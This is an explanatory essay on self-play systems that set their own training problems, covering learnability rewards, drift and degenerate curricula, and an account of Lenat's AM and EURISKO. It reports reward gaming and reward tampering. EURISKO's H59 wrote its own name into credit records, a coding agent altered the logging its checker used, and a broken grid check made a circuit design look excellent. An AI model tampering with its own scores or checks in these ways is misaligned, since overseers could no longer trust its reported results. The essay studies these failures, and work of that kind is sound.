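# Drift and self-gaming in systems that choose their own training problems

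## What it means for a system to choose its own training problems

Most machine-learning systems train on problems that people chose, such as labelled photographs, games with fixed rules, or mathematics questions with an answer key. A smaller group of systems write their own problems, try to solve them, score the attempts and use the scores to decide what to work on next. Researchers usually call the modern version self-play, or asymmetric self-play when one part sets tasks and another attempts them. The idea goes back at least to AM and EURISKO, programs the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built between 1976 and 1984 to discover mathematical concepts and rules of thumb. It became prominent again in 2025 with language models such as the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which writes short programs and reasons about what they do.

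The reasons for letting a system choose its own training problems are practical. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that good human-written problems are scarce and costly. It also raises a more speculative concern that a system that has passed human ability may learn little from human tasks. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on problems that are far too hard for the system. It never solves them and so learns nothing from them, but working through a series of easier problems first might help it succeed. In both approaches, the same system influences both the problems and the scoring.

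### The loop

Nearly all the recent systems use reinforcement learning. The program tries something and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for how well it went. A training procedure then adjusts the program to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. No one shows the program the right action, so the reward is its only guidance.

With small variations, one round of training goes like this:

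1. The proposer, the part of the system that writes problems, produces a candidate.
2. An automatic check tests whether the candidate is well formed and, where it can, works out the correct answer.
3. An admission gate, which is simply a rule, lets the candidate into the pool of training problems or throws it away.
4. The solver, the part that attempts problems, tries it several times.
5. The verifier marks each attempt right or wrong, and the marks become rewards for the solver and, by a separate formula, for the proposer.
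6. The training procedure updates both parts, and the next round begins.

In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), for example, the proposer writes a small Python function and an input for it, and the solver has to predict what the function will print. The computer runs the function twice, and the gate rejects it if it crashes or prints different things on the two runs.

The proposer and solver are often the same language model with different prompts. Other papers call the proposer a conjecturer, a challenger or a questioner. EURISKO loosely fits the same outline, but it uses if-then rules instead of a neural network and stored usefulness scores instead of rewards.

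The verifier varies most from system to system. It may check a proof, run a program, compare an answer with a reference text, or take a vote among the solver's own answers. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and rank verification signals from most to least trustworthy: formal proof checkers, running code, other models acting as judges, and a model's confidence in or agreement with itself. They report that the strength of demonstrated improvement roughly follows this ranking, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

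The gate determines which problems the solver can learn from, and the reward determines how the model changes in response to those problems. Either one can be well designed when the other is not. The two are easy to conflate, and Pu and colleagues criticize earlier work for doing so.

### A reward for problems of the right difficulty

If the proposer earned reward whenever the solver failed, it would drift towards impossible problems; if it earned reward whenever the solver succeeded, towards trivial ones. The usual compromise is a learnability reward, which depends on the solve rate *s*, the share of the solver's attempts at a problem that the verifier accepts. The simplest form, which Zhao and colleagues use, is

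reward = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1; otherwise reward = 1 − *s*.

With eight attempts at each problem the numbers come out as follows.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Solve rate *s* | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Eight attempts per problem is a realistic number. Bailey and colleagues sample eight proofs per theorem, and *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a system that makes eight attempts at each problem and drops every problem where none or all of them succeed before the solver trains on it. Many training procedures learn from differences among attempts at the same problem, so they have nothing to learn from when all eight get the same mark.

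In the table, one success in eight attempts earns the most and no success earns nothing, so a proposer that aims for the hardest problems the solver can manage will often earn nothing. Suppose the solver has a true chance *p* of getting a problem right, independently on each attempt. The average reward is then (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸, which peaks at about 0.65 when *p* is near 0.26. The proposer therefore earns the most on average from problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, which seems a sensible level of difficulty for practice.

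But the formula measures only difficulty. Suppose the goal is to prove a hard theorem about the three sides of a triangle. One proposed problem asks for the same result on the assumption that the sides come in order of length, a case that the full proof will need. Another joins half a dozen loosely related claims with "or" and is hard mainly because it is messy. If the solver proves each problem once in eight attempts, both score 0.875, even though only the first is a useful step toward the theorem.

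The example is partly based on Bailey and colleagues, who show both kinds of statement, written by their systems from the same unsolved theorem. The tangled one came from a proposer whose reward depended on the solve rate alone. To address this, they multiply the solve-rate reward by a language model's rating of how relevant and cleanly stated the problem is. *CompassPlay* (2026) starts from the same gap, noting that a verifier can establish that a solution is correct without measuring how much the solver would gain from training on the problem. It rewards a problem when training on it would push the solver in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. Both remedies use information that the solve rate does not contain, and I doubt any remedy can avoid doing so.

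### Gaming, drift and degeneration

Self-gaming means that a system raises the score its own evaluation gives it without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a proposer might ask, "Which number from one to four is written in the answer key?" A solver that spreads its guesses evenly is right a quarter of the time, so the question earns about 0.65 on average, the most the formula ever gives, even though there is nothing to learn from it. In *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) noticed the same weakness in their puzzle generator, ACES, which makes fifty attempts at each puzzle and favors puzzles with a low success rate. A puzzle that accepted answers at random one time in fifty would look extremely hard, though they never saw this happen.

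Objective drift is a growing gap between what a system in effect pursues and what its designers wanted, which arises as the system runs. Suppose the designers want a geometry prover, and the system picks topics by their past success. If algebra happens to go well in the first week, it gets more attempts, more successes and a higher rating, and by the tenth week the system hardly touches geometry. A goal that was wrong from the first day and stayed equally wrong would be a design error, not drift.

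A degenerate curriculum is a stream of self-chosen problems that still earns reward but no longer improves the solver on anything it is meant to learn. For example, a proposer might keep setting long multiplications with just enough digits that the solver gets half of them wrong. The reward stays at 0.5 every round, and the failure shows only in the solver's flat scores on a separate algebra test.

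The three overlap, and one run can show all of them. None requires anything like an intention to cheat.

### Four cases to keep apart

If a program can write to the file that stores its scores, the most direct way to get a better score is to edit that file, which does nothing to improve the work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls interference with the process that computes the reward "reward tampering", and separates it from "reward gaming", where the process is intact but the reward function is flawed. Lenat's best-known story about EURISKO is an example of tampering, in which a rule listed itself as a discoverer of other rules' finds. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes another, in which a coding agent that could modify itself changed the logging that its checker relied on.

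A system that exploits a fixed score does not change how the score is kept. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the standard example, from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the trained program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

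Problem generators do this too. ACES sorts its puzzles by the programming skills they require and favours rare combinations. In early trials, Pourcel and colleagues found that the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles with impressive lists of skills in their descriptions. The labelling model based its labels on those lists, and the mislabelled puzzles then served as examples for the next batch. Separating the description from the puzzle-writing step reduced the problem. This case is closer to CoastRunners than to a corrupted record because, although the labels were false, the labelling process ran as designed on misleading input. PAIRED, a method that trains a level generator alongside two players, had a related problem. The generator earned reward for levels on which one player did much better than the other. Dharna and colleagues report that, in a robotics trial, it appeared to recognise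 which player it was facing and made levels easy for one and hard for the other.

A system may also change the criteria themselves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an agent that influences how its reward function is trained or updated, and in the extreme case replaces that function with one that always returns the maximum. Chen and colleagues treat the main dividing line in their field as the one between systems that improve against a fixed outside evaluator and systems that also modify what counts as improvement.

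A system can change its own criteria without gaming them, though. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a system that deliberately replaces its own evaluators. One evaluator stays frozen for a stretch of the search while challengers develop alongside it. A challenger takes over only if it does better on a held-out set of cases with known answers. The search cannot rewrite this set, which guards against gaming. After a replacement, the system erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of a set of held-out coding tasks, against 75.0% for a version with a fixed evaluator.

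The problem set can also shrink through innocent narrowing, in which the scores are correct and nothing exploits a loophole. A language model left to write problems tends to write the likely ones. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes proposers that favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer, more demanding ones, such as subtle metaphors or unusual logical paradoxes. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes a matching risk for the solver, which may over-specialise in the narrow range of problems it sees. A rough test for innocent narrowing is whether it would persist with the proposer's reward switched off. Bailey and colleagues ran something close to that test by freezing their proposer, which left it no reward to exploit. The supply of useful problems still dwindled as the solver mastered the range the proposer could produce.

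The distinctions matter because each case needs a different fix. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) covers the first two cases. It argues that a flawed score needs to be replaced with a better one, while tampering requires a design in which the system cannot reach its own reward signal. A better score doesn't help if the system can overwrite the result, and preventing tampering doesn't widen a narrow range of problems.

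### What a fixed problem set prevents

Suppose people write ten thousand problems with answers and then freeze the set. The set can no longer narrow, whether through innocent drift or gaming. Because the system no longer proposes problems, it also can't use any exploit that depends on writing a peculiar one, such as the guessing question or the tangle of "or" clauses.

A solver can still exploit its training problems when people write them and keep them fixed. The CoastRunners exploit occurred on a course that people designed and that stayed the same throughout training. A program can also still edit the record, since this depends on what it can write to and has little to do with who wrote the questions. Frozen answers keep the marking criteria fixed for as long as training uses them, but if people freeze only the questions and the model marks itself by majority vote, the criteria can still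 change.

A fixed set also keeps errors from compounding. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment on fixed problems in which training with a verifier that had up to 15% of its labels wrong still gave most of the benefit of training with a clean one. In a closed loop, bad problems enter the pool and shift what the proposer writes next, which brings in more bad problems. People looked for alternatives to fixed sets because the problems run out and the model learns nothing from those that are too hard.

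### The kinds of evidence

Lenat's case reports are first-hand and detailed, but he alone chose what to include, and few others could run his programs. Later critics could check the reports for consistency more easily than they could repeat the work. Collections of anecdotes have a similar weakness. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 episodes, 16 of them newly documented, and chose them because they were surprising. The collection therefore shows that such episodes occur but provides little evidence of how often.

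Builders' reports on recent systems include measurements, but the method's designers usually took them, often from runs too short to show slow decay. Controlled experiments are better at isolating causes but narrower in scope. Pu and colleagues, for example, used one model of four billion parameters and two kinds of task. Long training runs can reveal slow decay, but there are few of them because they are expensive. Theory gives exact results under assumptions that may not hold in real training, and safety tests detect only the behaviour they are designed to detect.

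Nearly all of the modern evidence is very new. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 74% of the papers date from 2026. Outsiders also know only as much about work inside the leading companies as those companies publish.

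## Lenat's own reports on AM and EURISKO

Most of the first-hand information about AM and EURISKO comes from Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis and a series of his journal papers from 1982 and 1983. Both programs applied hundreds of if-then rules, called heuristics, to a store of concepts written in the programming language Lisp. Each program repeatedly chose a small task, did it and judged the result. Most of the problems Lenat reports began when the program was choosing a task or judging a result.

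### How AM chose its next task

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics. Each concept had about two dozen slots, most of them initially empty, for its definition, examples, generalizations and so on. The program's only activity was to pick a slot and try to fill it. Its heuristics could also create new concepts with empty slots of their own, so the amount of possible work kept growing.

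AM kept candidate tasks on an agenda, a list sorted by priority. The heuristic that proposed a task attached a reason to it and rated the reason from 0 to 1000. In one of Lenat's examples, AM tests 244 random pairs of lists for equality and only two pass. When a test rarely succeeds, a heuristic proposes a looser version and rates the reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, here 3 × 242/2 = 363. Loosening an equality test this way led AM to the concept of two collections having the same length, and from there to numbers.

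A single formula turned the ratings (R₁, R₂ and so on) into a priority:

priority = (√(R₁² + R₂² + …) ÷ 1000, capped at 1) × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the slot + 0.5 × worth of the concept)

For example, the task of checking the examples of prime numbers has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 648, which gives 0.648. Checking has a worth of 100, the examples slot 700 and the concept of primes 800, so the second bracket comes to 630. Multiplying the two gives a priority of about 408. AM always took the task at the top of the list and allotted it roughly one second of processor time for every ten points of priority, so this task would get about 40 seconds.

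Lenat wrote the formula and all the small rating functions by hand, and AM could not alter them. It could only raise or lower the worth of a concept as results came in. Lenat knew of some weak points, including that AM compared reasons as strings of text and so counted the same reason twice if it was worded differently. He also had to keep the worth of the examples slot above that of the specializations slot, because otherwise AM could go on narrowing a concept "long after the concept has been constrained into vacuousness". Only this hand-set value prevented a degenerate curriculum, in which every step had a respectable reason but there was nothing left to find.

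He then deliberately damaged the agenda to see which parts mattered. When he set every concept's starting worth to 200, AM made much the same discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long. Choosing at random among the top twenty tasks also slowed it about threefold. When he ranked tasks only by how many reasons they had, ignoring the ratings, whole classes of work disappeared. AM never checked examples, for instance, because those tasks rarely had more than one or two reasons. Lenat warned that AM was too improvised for the numbers to mean much, but this last result doesn't depend on exact numbers. A small change in how a system scores its options can remove a kind of work without the loss being visible in the scores.

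### Why AM's yield fell

A typical run took about an hour of processor time and 200 tasks, and ended with about 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that the new ones included 25 winners, 100 acceptable concepts and 60 losers. The successes included prime numbers and the conjecture that every number factors into primes in exactly one way.

The quality of AM's results was already declining by then. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) gives examples from later in the run, such as the class of numbers that are both odd and even. AM also conjectured that 3, 5 and 7 are the only three primes spaced two apart, but it had nothing to explain why. When Lenat added a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, quality soon declined there too, and adding heuristics specific to geometry delayed the decline.

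Lenat's first explanation was that AM had moved on to new concepts but was still using its old heuristics. It defined twin primes in terms of primes, primes in terms of divisors, and so on down through multiplication and addition to the union of sets. That was the first concept in the chain with a few heuristics attached, so AM was using heuristics about sets to do number theory.

In *EURISKO*, the main report of 1983, Lenat puts more weight on a different cause, which is that AM had been modifying short pieces of Lisp code rather than mathematical ideas. Each concept was defined by a small program that tested whether something was an instance of it. The definition of "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that all its elements were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a test for lists of lists, which is a sensible concept. Edits like this often worked because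 Lisp is close to mathematics, and simple mathematical ideas can be written as very short programs.

AM built new concepts out of old ones, and the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The edits that had worked on short definitions then stopped producing much of use. Lenat remarks elsewhere that most small changes to a program have either no effect or a drastic, usually catastrophic one, and a longer definition has more places to make such a change.

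The two explanations are compatible, but one suggests adding new heuristics and the other suggests a new notation in which useful concepts are short again. Over the next six years, Lenat found that he could not get new heuristics without a new notation.

AM's decline most resembles innocent narrowing, one of the four cases in the background, although its range of topics kept widening and only the share of useful results shrank. AM did not falsify records or exploit loopholes, and its standards did not change. Lenat also ran something close to the test of switching off the reward. He made AM choose tasks at random from an agenda that never dropped any, and he set all starting worths equal. New concepts multiplied, most of them poor, and he judged that AM had slowed by a factor of a hundred or more. The scoring had therefore been limiting the decline, and something else caused it.

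### What EURISKO could edit

EURISKO began as a proposal to treat heuristics as another subject to explore, and to apply the heuristics that had worked on sets and numbers to each other. At first the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an If part and a Then part, and many of these were over a page of Lisp, so they had a worse version of the problem with AM's late definitions.

Lenat solved this by breaking each heuristic into dozens of small labelled slots. One slot held a quick test of whether the rule might be relevant, another held a slower test of whether it was, and others held particular kinds of action, such as defining a concept or printing a message. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and simple edits began to produce usable rules again.

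A heuristic now had the same format as a number or a warship, a record that Lenat called a unit. Any rule that could edit units could therefore edit other rules, or itself. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives an example where this went well. A rule that tended to use a lot of processor time was applied to itself and produced a copy with the added condition that plenty of time be available. The copy's score rose while the original's fell, and EURISKO eventually archived the original.

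The score, called Worth, was a number from 0 to 1000, and a unit could have two. The unit for a weapon called the energy gun had one score for how useful the gun was on a ship, which fell from 500 to 100 as ships carrying it lost simulated battles. The other score, for how useful the unit was for the program to study, fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO looked for analogies with other weapons and found little. The first score followed the gun's results quite well, but the program missed the main reason for the defeats. It also concluded from them that it should avoid having many weapons that cannot hit at long range. Lenat thought this was good advice, but the ships lost mainly because enough armor made a ship immune to the gun.

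Heuristics did much of this scoring as part of their normal operation. One rule, which loosened tests that rarely came out true, also cut such a test's Worth by 10 percent and raised the Worth of its generalizations by 20 percent.

Each unit also recorded its creator, either the person who typed it in or the heuristic that made it. These records helped the program assign credit and let it look for patterns in where good and bad ideas came from.

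Finally, EURISKO could edit its own main loop, because the loop was itself a set of units. The program selected a topic, then a task within the topic, then a heuristic for the task. At each level it carried out its choice and then ran what Lenat called a post-mortem, which recorded such things as the time and memory used and the new units created. *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981), a draft by one of Lenat's co-workers, describes essentially everything in the system as explicit and easy to modify, whereas AM could not modify its agenda and interest functions. Greiner adds that users, rather than the program, were still making almost all the significant changes at that point.

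EURISKO's users could only make requests, because the program turned each typed instruction into a task with very high, but not infinite, priority. A stored model of the user influenced how it treated requests and interruptions, and it answered interruptions quickly only because its courtesy rules required it. This was mostly a matter of style in a laboratory program whose author could always turn off the machine, and none of the incidents below depended on it. But it meant that people controlled the program partly through rules of the same kind as those it was rewriting.

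### H59 and the protected level

H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. It did this by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture appeared with high Worth. Lenat's group could not at first see why H59 rated so highly, and found out by watching it run.

Lenat's 1982 paper gives an earlier account that includes the timing. The rule made no real contribution. Just before the program assigned credit and blame, the rule searched all the new concepts for those with high Worth and added its own name to their records. The credit step then worked as designed and rewarded every rule named in those records.

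Suppose, for illustration, that the program adds ten points to each listed discoverer of a valued idea, and a session produces twenty such ideas. A rule that helped find three of them gains 30 points, while H59, listed for all twenty, gains 200. H59 can also outscore all the rules credited only for ideas they helped find, in every session, since none of them contributes to every idea.

Lenat remarked in 1982 that nothing was "wrong" with H59's policy except that in the long run it failed to lead to better results. That seems right, and it explains why EURISKO could not easily catch the problem. H59's entry was bad because it was false, but adding a name to a creator record was a legal operation. EURISKO usually identified useless rules by their low Worth, and H59 was inflating its own Worth, so a person had to look at what the rule did.

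The fault was harder to repair than to find. As Lenat explains in 1983, the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could also have edited any safeguard written in it, such as a check on creator records. The group finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

Lenat gives the protected level a single sentence. He does not list what it contained or report whether it ever blocked a later rule. Its contents matter because H59, as he describes it, changed no code and only wrote a name in a slot that rules could write to. Freezing only the code that awards credit would not have stopped it. The protected code would also have had to control the entries, for example by keeping its own record of which rule was running when a conjecture appeared and ignoring any other name. Lenat's version may have done something like this.

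H59 is the clearest case of tampering with the record in Lenat's reports. It also meets the definition of objective drift on a small scale, because the gap between Worth and usefulness appeared while the program ran and grew with each false entry.

### The rule against machine-made rules

The second odd incident in the 1983 paper happened during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment". EURISKO produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Because this heuristic was itself machine-made, EURISKO deleted it among the first, which ended the purge.

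The outcome depended on the order in which the program deleted its machine-made rules, and Lenat himself puts it down to luck. If the program had worked through them in random order, it would on average have deleted about half before it reached the one responsible, and if it had reached that one last, it would have deleted them all.

This heuristic changed the criteria for a good rule. It raised no score, so it was not gaming, but it could have done more damage than H59, which corrupted one kind of record and left the other rules alone. The project's purpose was to learn new heuristics, and a completed purge would have left EURISKO with only the heuristics that people had typed in.

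### H12 and the rules EURISKO wrote against its own mistakes

In the H12 example, EURISKO made an error and corrected it. The program had used H12 successfully many times. Another heuristic recommended generalizing any operator with such a record, so EURISKO added a task to generalize H12 to its agenda and eventually reached it.

One of the heuristics that applied to the task replaced AND with OR between the conditions in H12's quick relevance test. The new version passed its quick test much more often, since only one condition had to hold. But it passed the slower, real test no more often than before, and the quick test ran no faster, so the change only added false alarms.

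EURISKO detected this and deleted the new version. It then wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake if it had existed earlier:

- Never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalize the quick relevance test of a heuristic.
- Never change the main connective in any slot.

Most of these were too sweeping, so the program gave each only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of how each performed. The first, and a variant of the second, became permanent.

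Lenat had told a similar story a year earlier, with a worse outcome, about a different rule, H13, which proposed specialized versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. Its quick test checked that the task was to specialize something and that the program had not yet chosen which slot to specialize. An edit removed the second condition. The mutant then fired after the program had made the choice as well, producing a continuous stream of new tasks and eventually new concepts. Another heuristic detected the buildup of uninvestigated concepts. EURISKO destroyed the mutant and wrote a rule against replacing "and" in the If part of a heuristic. The two accounts may describe separate episodes, or one episode that changed in the retelling.

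The 1982 paper also includes a before-and-after comparison, which is rare in this literature. Lenat took the four machine-made heuristics with the highest Worth, including the one about "and", added them to EURISKO's starting state and ran the program again. In both runs, H13 applied to itself and produced variants.

| Variants of H13 | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| More specialized and potentially useful | 2 | 2 |
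| Different in appearance only | 4 | 4 |
| Same action, but applicable less often | 180 | 9 |
| So specialized that they would essentially never fire | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |

The second run needed 75 tasks, down from 500 in the first, and 9 minutes of processor time, down from 34. Nearly all the saving came from dropping variants that were foolish but harmless. Both useful variants survived, but so did four harmful ones, which Lenat could remove only by writing new pruning rules by hand. The result is evidence that a program can improve the ideas it generates, but it comes from one rule on one job. The four heuristics had come out of that same job, so the result shows little about how they would do on anything new.

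Both mutants were ordinary bad edits that gained nothing in score, so neither belongs in any of the four cases. The rules that EURISKO wrote afterwards changed its criteria, since they altered which edits the program could make, but they were not a form of gaming, and neither were the evaluator replacements in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. EURISKO also had some protection against bad rules, because it tried each new prohibition only part of the time and could compare the results. The rule against machine-made rules seems to have taken effect without such a trial.

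### Damage to the program's own machinery

EURISKO had units for about 200 common Lisp functions and for roughly half of its own, so it could experiment on the software it ran on. The Lisp function EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, while EQ makes the much quicker check of whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO worked out from examples that EQ was a stricter version of EQUAL, then found that putting an EQ test in front of EQUAL made EQUAL faster. This surprised Lenat and exposed a small bug in the version of Lisp he was using, which its maintainers fixed.

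The trouble came from a very general heuristic: if one function can often do the job of another and uses fewer resources, replace the second with the first wherever possible. This can introduce many errors, because a function that often works as a substitute doesn't always work as one. EURISKO replaced EQUAL with EQ throughout its own code. Occasionally this helped, but Lenat reports that most of the substitutions were "downright bugs". EURISKO also came to prefer NCONC to APPEND. Both join lists, but NCONC overwrites one of the originals, which is fast but can corrupt anything else that uses that list.

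EURISKO discovered the basic indivisible objects that Lisp programmers call atoms by studying which structures could be EQUAL without being EQ, and then taking everything else. It could then overwrite part of the atoms' storage, which destroyed the environment it was running in. Lenat enjoyed the parallel with humankind's discovery of atoms, and says the destruction was hard to prevent once the program was capable of it. The episode also produced a useful new category for functions that are fast but dangerous.

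The substitutions exploited a fixed score. The faster functions did well on the heuristic's two measures, speed and rough interchangeability, and the heuristic did not check correctness. The same line of exploration damaged the environment as a side effect. This damage raised no score, so it was not tampering in the sense that H59 was, but it shows how little separated the program's experiments from the system that ran them.

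A stranger case comes from computer chip design. Lenat describes a heuristic for studying each condition separately in definitions that join several conditions with AND. In Lisp, AND can also mean "make the second check only if the first succeeds". In one piece of code, the early conditions checked that a position lay inside a grid before the last one checked its neighbors. EURISKO dropped the early conditions, and the grid then wrapped around, so that a cell on the right-hand edge had a neighbor on the left-hand edge. On this grid, the program found a remarkably small design for a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. People discovered the bug when they examined the design closely. Lenat points out that the design would work if someone built it as a strip, gave it a half-twist and joined the ends.

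This is closest to tampering, though it was accidental and did not involve a stored score. The standard for a good circuit stayed the same, but the program had broken the checks for whether a circuit met it, so the result looked excellent. A system that can edit its own tests should probably treat an unusually good result as a reason to inspect them.

Lenat had made the control loop editable so that EURISKO could improve it, but the program's changes to its own control code "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to its inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. Long runs also produced infinite loops, for instance when a mutant heuristic altered the situation so that something would soon trigger it again. These malfunctions fall outside the four cases, although an infinite loop does resemble a degenerate curriculum because it keeps supplying work that leads nowhere.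 A broken control loop is usually easy to notice because the program stops or hangs. I find H59's kind of failure more worrying because it left the program running smoothly, with better scores than before.

### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's best-known success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game that is part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player has a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships under well over a hundred pages of rules. The design largely decides the battle. A fleet can have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 design choices, so there are far too many legal designs for anyone to search systematically.

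Lenat's group added 146 units by hand to describe the game's weapons, kinds of damage and procedures. They also gave EURISKO a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to the best fleet the game's designers had found in their own computer analysis. The program altered the fleet and simulated a battle between the old and new versions, which took 2 to 30 minutes. It then looked for a general rule that would have favored the winner, checked the rule against past battles, and used the rules that passed to guide the next alterations. The process took 1,300 hours of computing. Each morning Lenat removed rules he thought bad and rewarded ones he liked, and he split the credit for the eventual win about 60/40 between himself and the program. Critics later disputed part of this account.

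EURISKO's resulting fleet had 96 ships out of a permitted 100. Most were slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Nearly all the other finalists brought about twenty big, fairly agile ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about 5, which left 81 against 15. After the second exchange it was 70 against 11, and after two more it was 46 against 1.

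Some of the fleet's strength came from oddities in the rules:

- A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.
- Most ships carried a single laser that was useless in combat. It was there to absorb damage, because of the way the rules distributed hits.
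- One tiny, unarmored ship was so agile that practically nothing could hit it. EURISKO had come across the idea when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a losing fleet and the winners could not finish it off.

In the 1981 final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, it could leave only the little ship in the front line, repair all the others behind it and start the battle again, as many times as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered. Lenat says nobody connected with the program had played the game before the tournament.

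The organizers changed the rules to ban the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. According to Lenat's companion paper, they also stopped fighters from flying to the battle without a carrier, and weakened the tactic of using warships as reserve fuel tankers that could trade places with damaged ships. But the revisions opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a damaged ship fire on and sink itself so that it would not slow down the fleet. For 1982, EURISKO produced almost the opposite of its first fleet, mostly very fast ships with no armor, and won again.

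### Was the fleet at fault in the same way as H59?

In both cases, a search found something that scored well for reasons the designers of the scoring had not foreseen. Lenat described his program's findings as anomalies and unrealistic loopholes in the rules. He said that finding such loopholes was not in itself bad, because the goal was to win the tournament, and he did not claim that the program had learned anything about naval warfare.

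I think he was right about that, and that the fleet was not a case of self-gaming. EURISKO's simulated battles were meant to test whether a fleet would win under the published rules, and the fleet won twice under those rules, against opponents and before judges that the program did not control. By contrast, H59's Worth was meant to measure how much the rule contributed, and the rule contributed nothing.

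Unlike Lenat, the organizers wanted fleets that resembled sensible fleets, and they saw the 101-member crew as exploiting a fixed score, much like the boat in CoastRunners. The mechanism is the same in both games, but the people training the boat wanted it to finish the race, whereas Lenat wanted exactly what he got. If a navy had used the same simulator and the same program to choose real ships, the resulting fleet would have been a failure.

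Whether a loophole is a fault depends on what the people running the system asked for. Judging H59 as a fault doesn't depend on that in the same way, because it is hard to think of a purpose for EURISKO's creator records that a false entry would serve.

The two cases also differ in what EURISKO could change. It could search the rulebook for gaps but could not edit it. The organizers could rewrite the rulebook between tournaments, though each revision left new gaps. In the H59 case, until Lenat added the protected level, the rules he was trying to restrain could have altered any revision he made.

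## How far the AM and EURISKO reports can be trusted

Lenat alone chose which episodes to report, and few others could run his programs, so outsiders needed enough published detail to rebuild them. The first serious criticism of AM was that he hadn't published that detail.

### The program on paper and the program that ran

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, complained that artificial-intelligence researchers kept building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory in them, which left other researchers with nothing stable to build on. They used AM as their example because its performance was striking but its techniques remained obscure.

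Lenat's thesis presents AM as a simple loop that uses a few hundred separate rules. Ritchie and Hanna pointed out that some of the rules could not have been separate, because their conditions depended on what other rules had already tried. Other rules used terms that Lenat never defined. One applied when two expressions were "structurally similar", so anyone rebuilding AM would have to invent a test of similarity, and the discoveries might depend on that test. Another rule raised the priority of tasks involving any concept the user had recently mentioned, so Lenat could steer a run through what he typed.

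Lenat accepted much of this. He had often written several cooperating rules as one large block of code, so the running program had about 150 rules, not the 243 he had listed. He also confirmed his critics' guess about the rules that suggested new tasks. AM kept them in one long list and ran them all whenever the top task's priority fell below a shifting threshold. But he maintained that the main loop was as he had described it and the complications were inside the rules.

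That is a fair defence of the loop, but the discoveries came from the rules. Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, a sympathetic collection of Lenat's papers, attributes misunderstandings in the later criticism to the informal pseudocode in the thesis. Even on this view, a reader of the thesis sees a tidied paraphrase of AM. The same caution applies to EURISKO, because Lenat's 1983 report describes H59, the rule that credited itself with other rules' finds, in a few sentences and includes none of its code.

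### Lisp's share of the credit

Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown replied to Ritchie and Hanna in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), which began on the next page of the same journal. They focus on why AM succeeded and why the same approach then did so badly at finding heuristics. Their answer is the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. They concede that any program generating enough short pieces of Lisp will produce some that an onlooker can read as sophisticated mathematics. They find this property of Lisp interesting in itself and suggest looking for other notations that have it.

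Lenat had already made this concession in 1983, before the criticism, when he wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". He had also drawn up a list of conditions for successful discovery from his experience with AM and EURISKO, then used it to explain what had happened to the two programs. He called this circular and said that only new work could test the explanation.

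Lenat estimated that choosing tasks at random slowed AM at least a hundredfold, which suggests that its heuristics saved a great deal of time, even if Lisp made the useful concepts easy to reach. But the concession about Lisp limits what we can conclude from AM's decline. If the yield fell because Lisp no longer suited the definitions, a program with a different notation might decline sooner, later or not at all.

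### Haase's partial rebuild

Ken Haase, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closest to checking the work independently. He reimplemented parts of AM and EURISKO, and based the first version of his own discovery program, CYRANO, almost directly on Lenat's descriptions. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) reports that CYRANO, like AM, got from operations on sets to numbers and operations on numbers. This step, AM's most famous, therefore doesn't depend on something hidden in Lenat's code, although CYRANO took it by a different mechanism.

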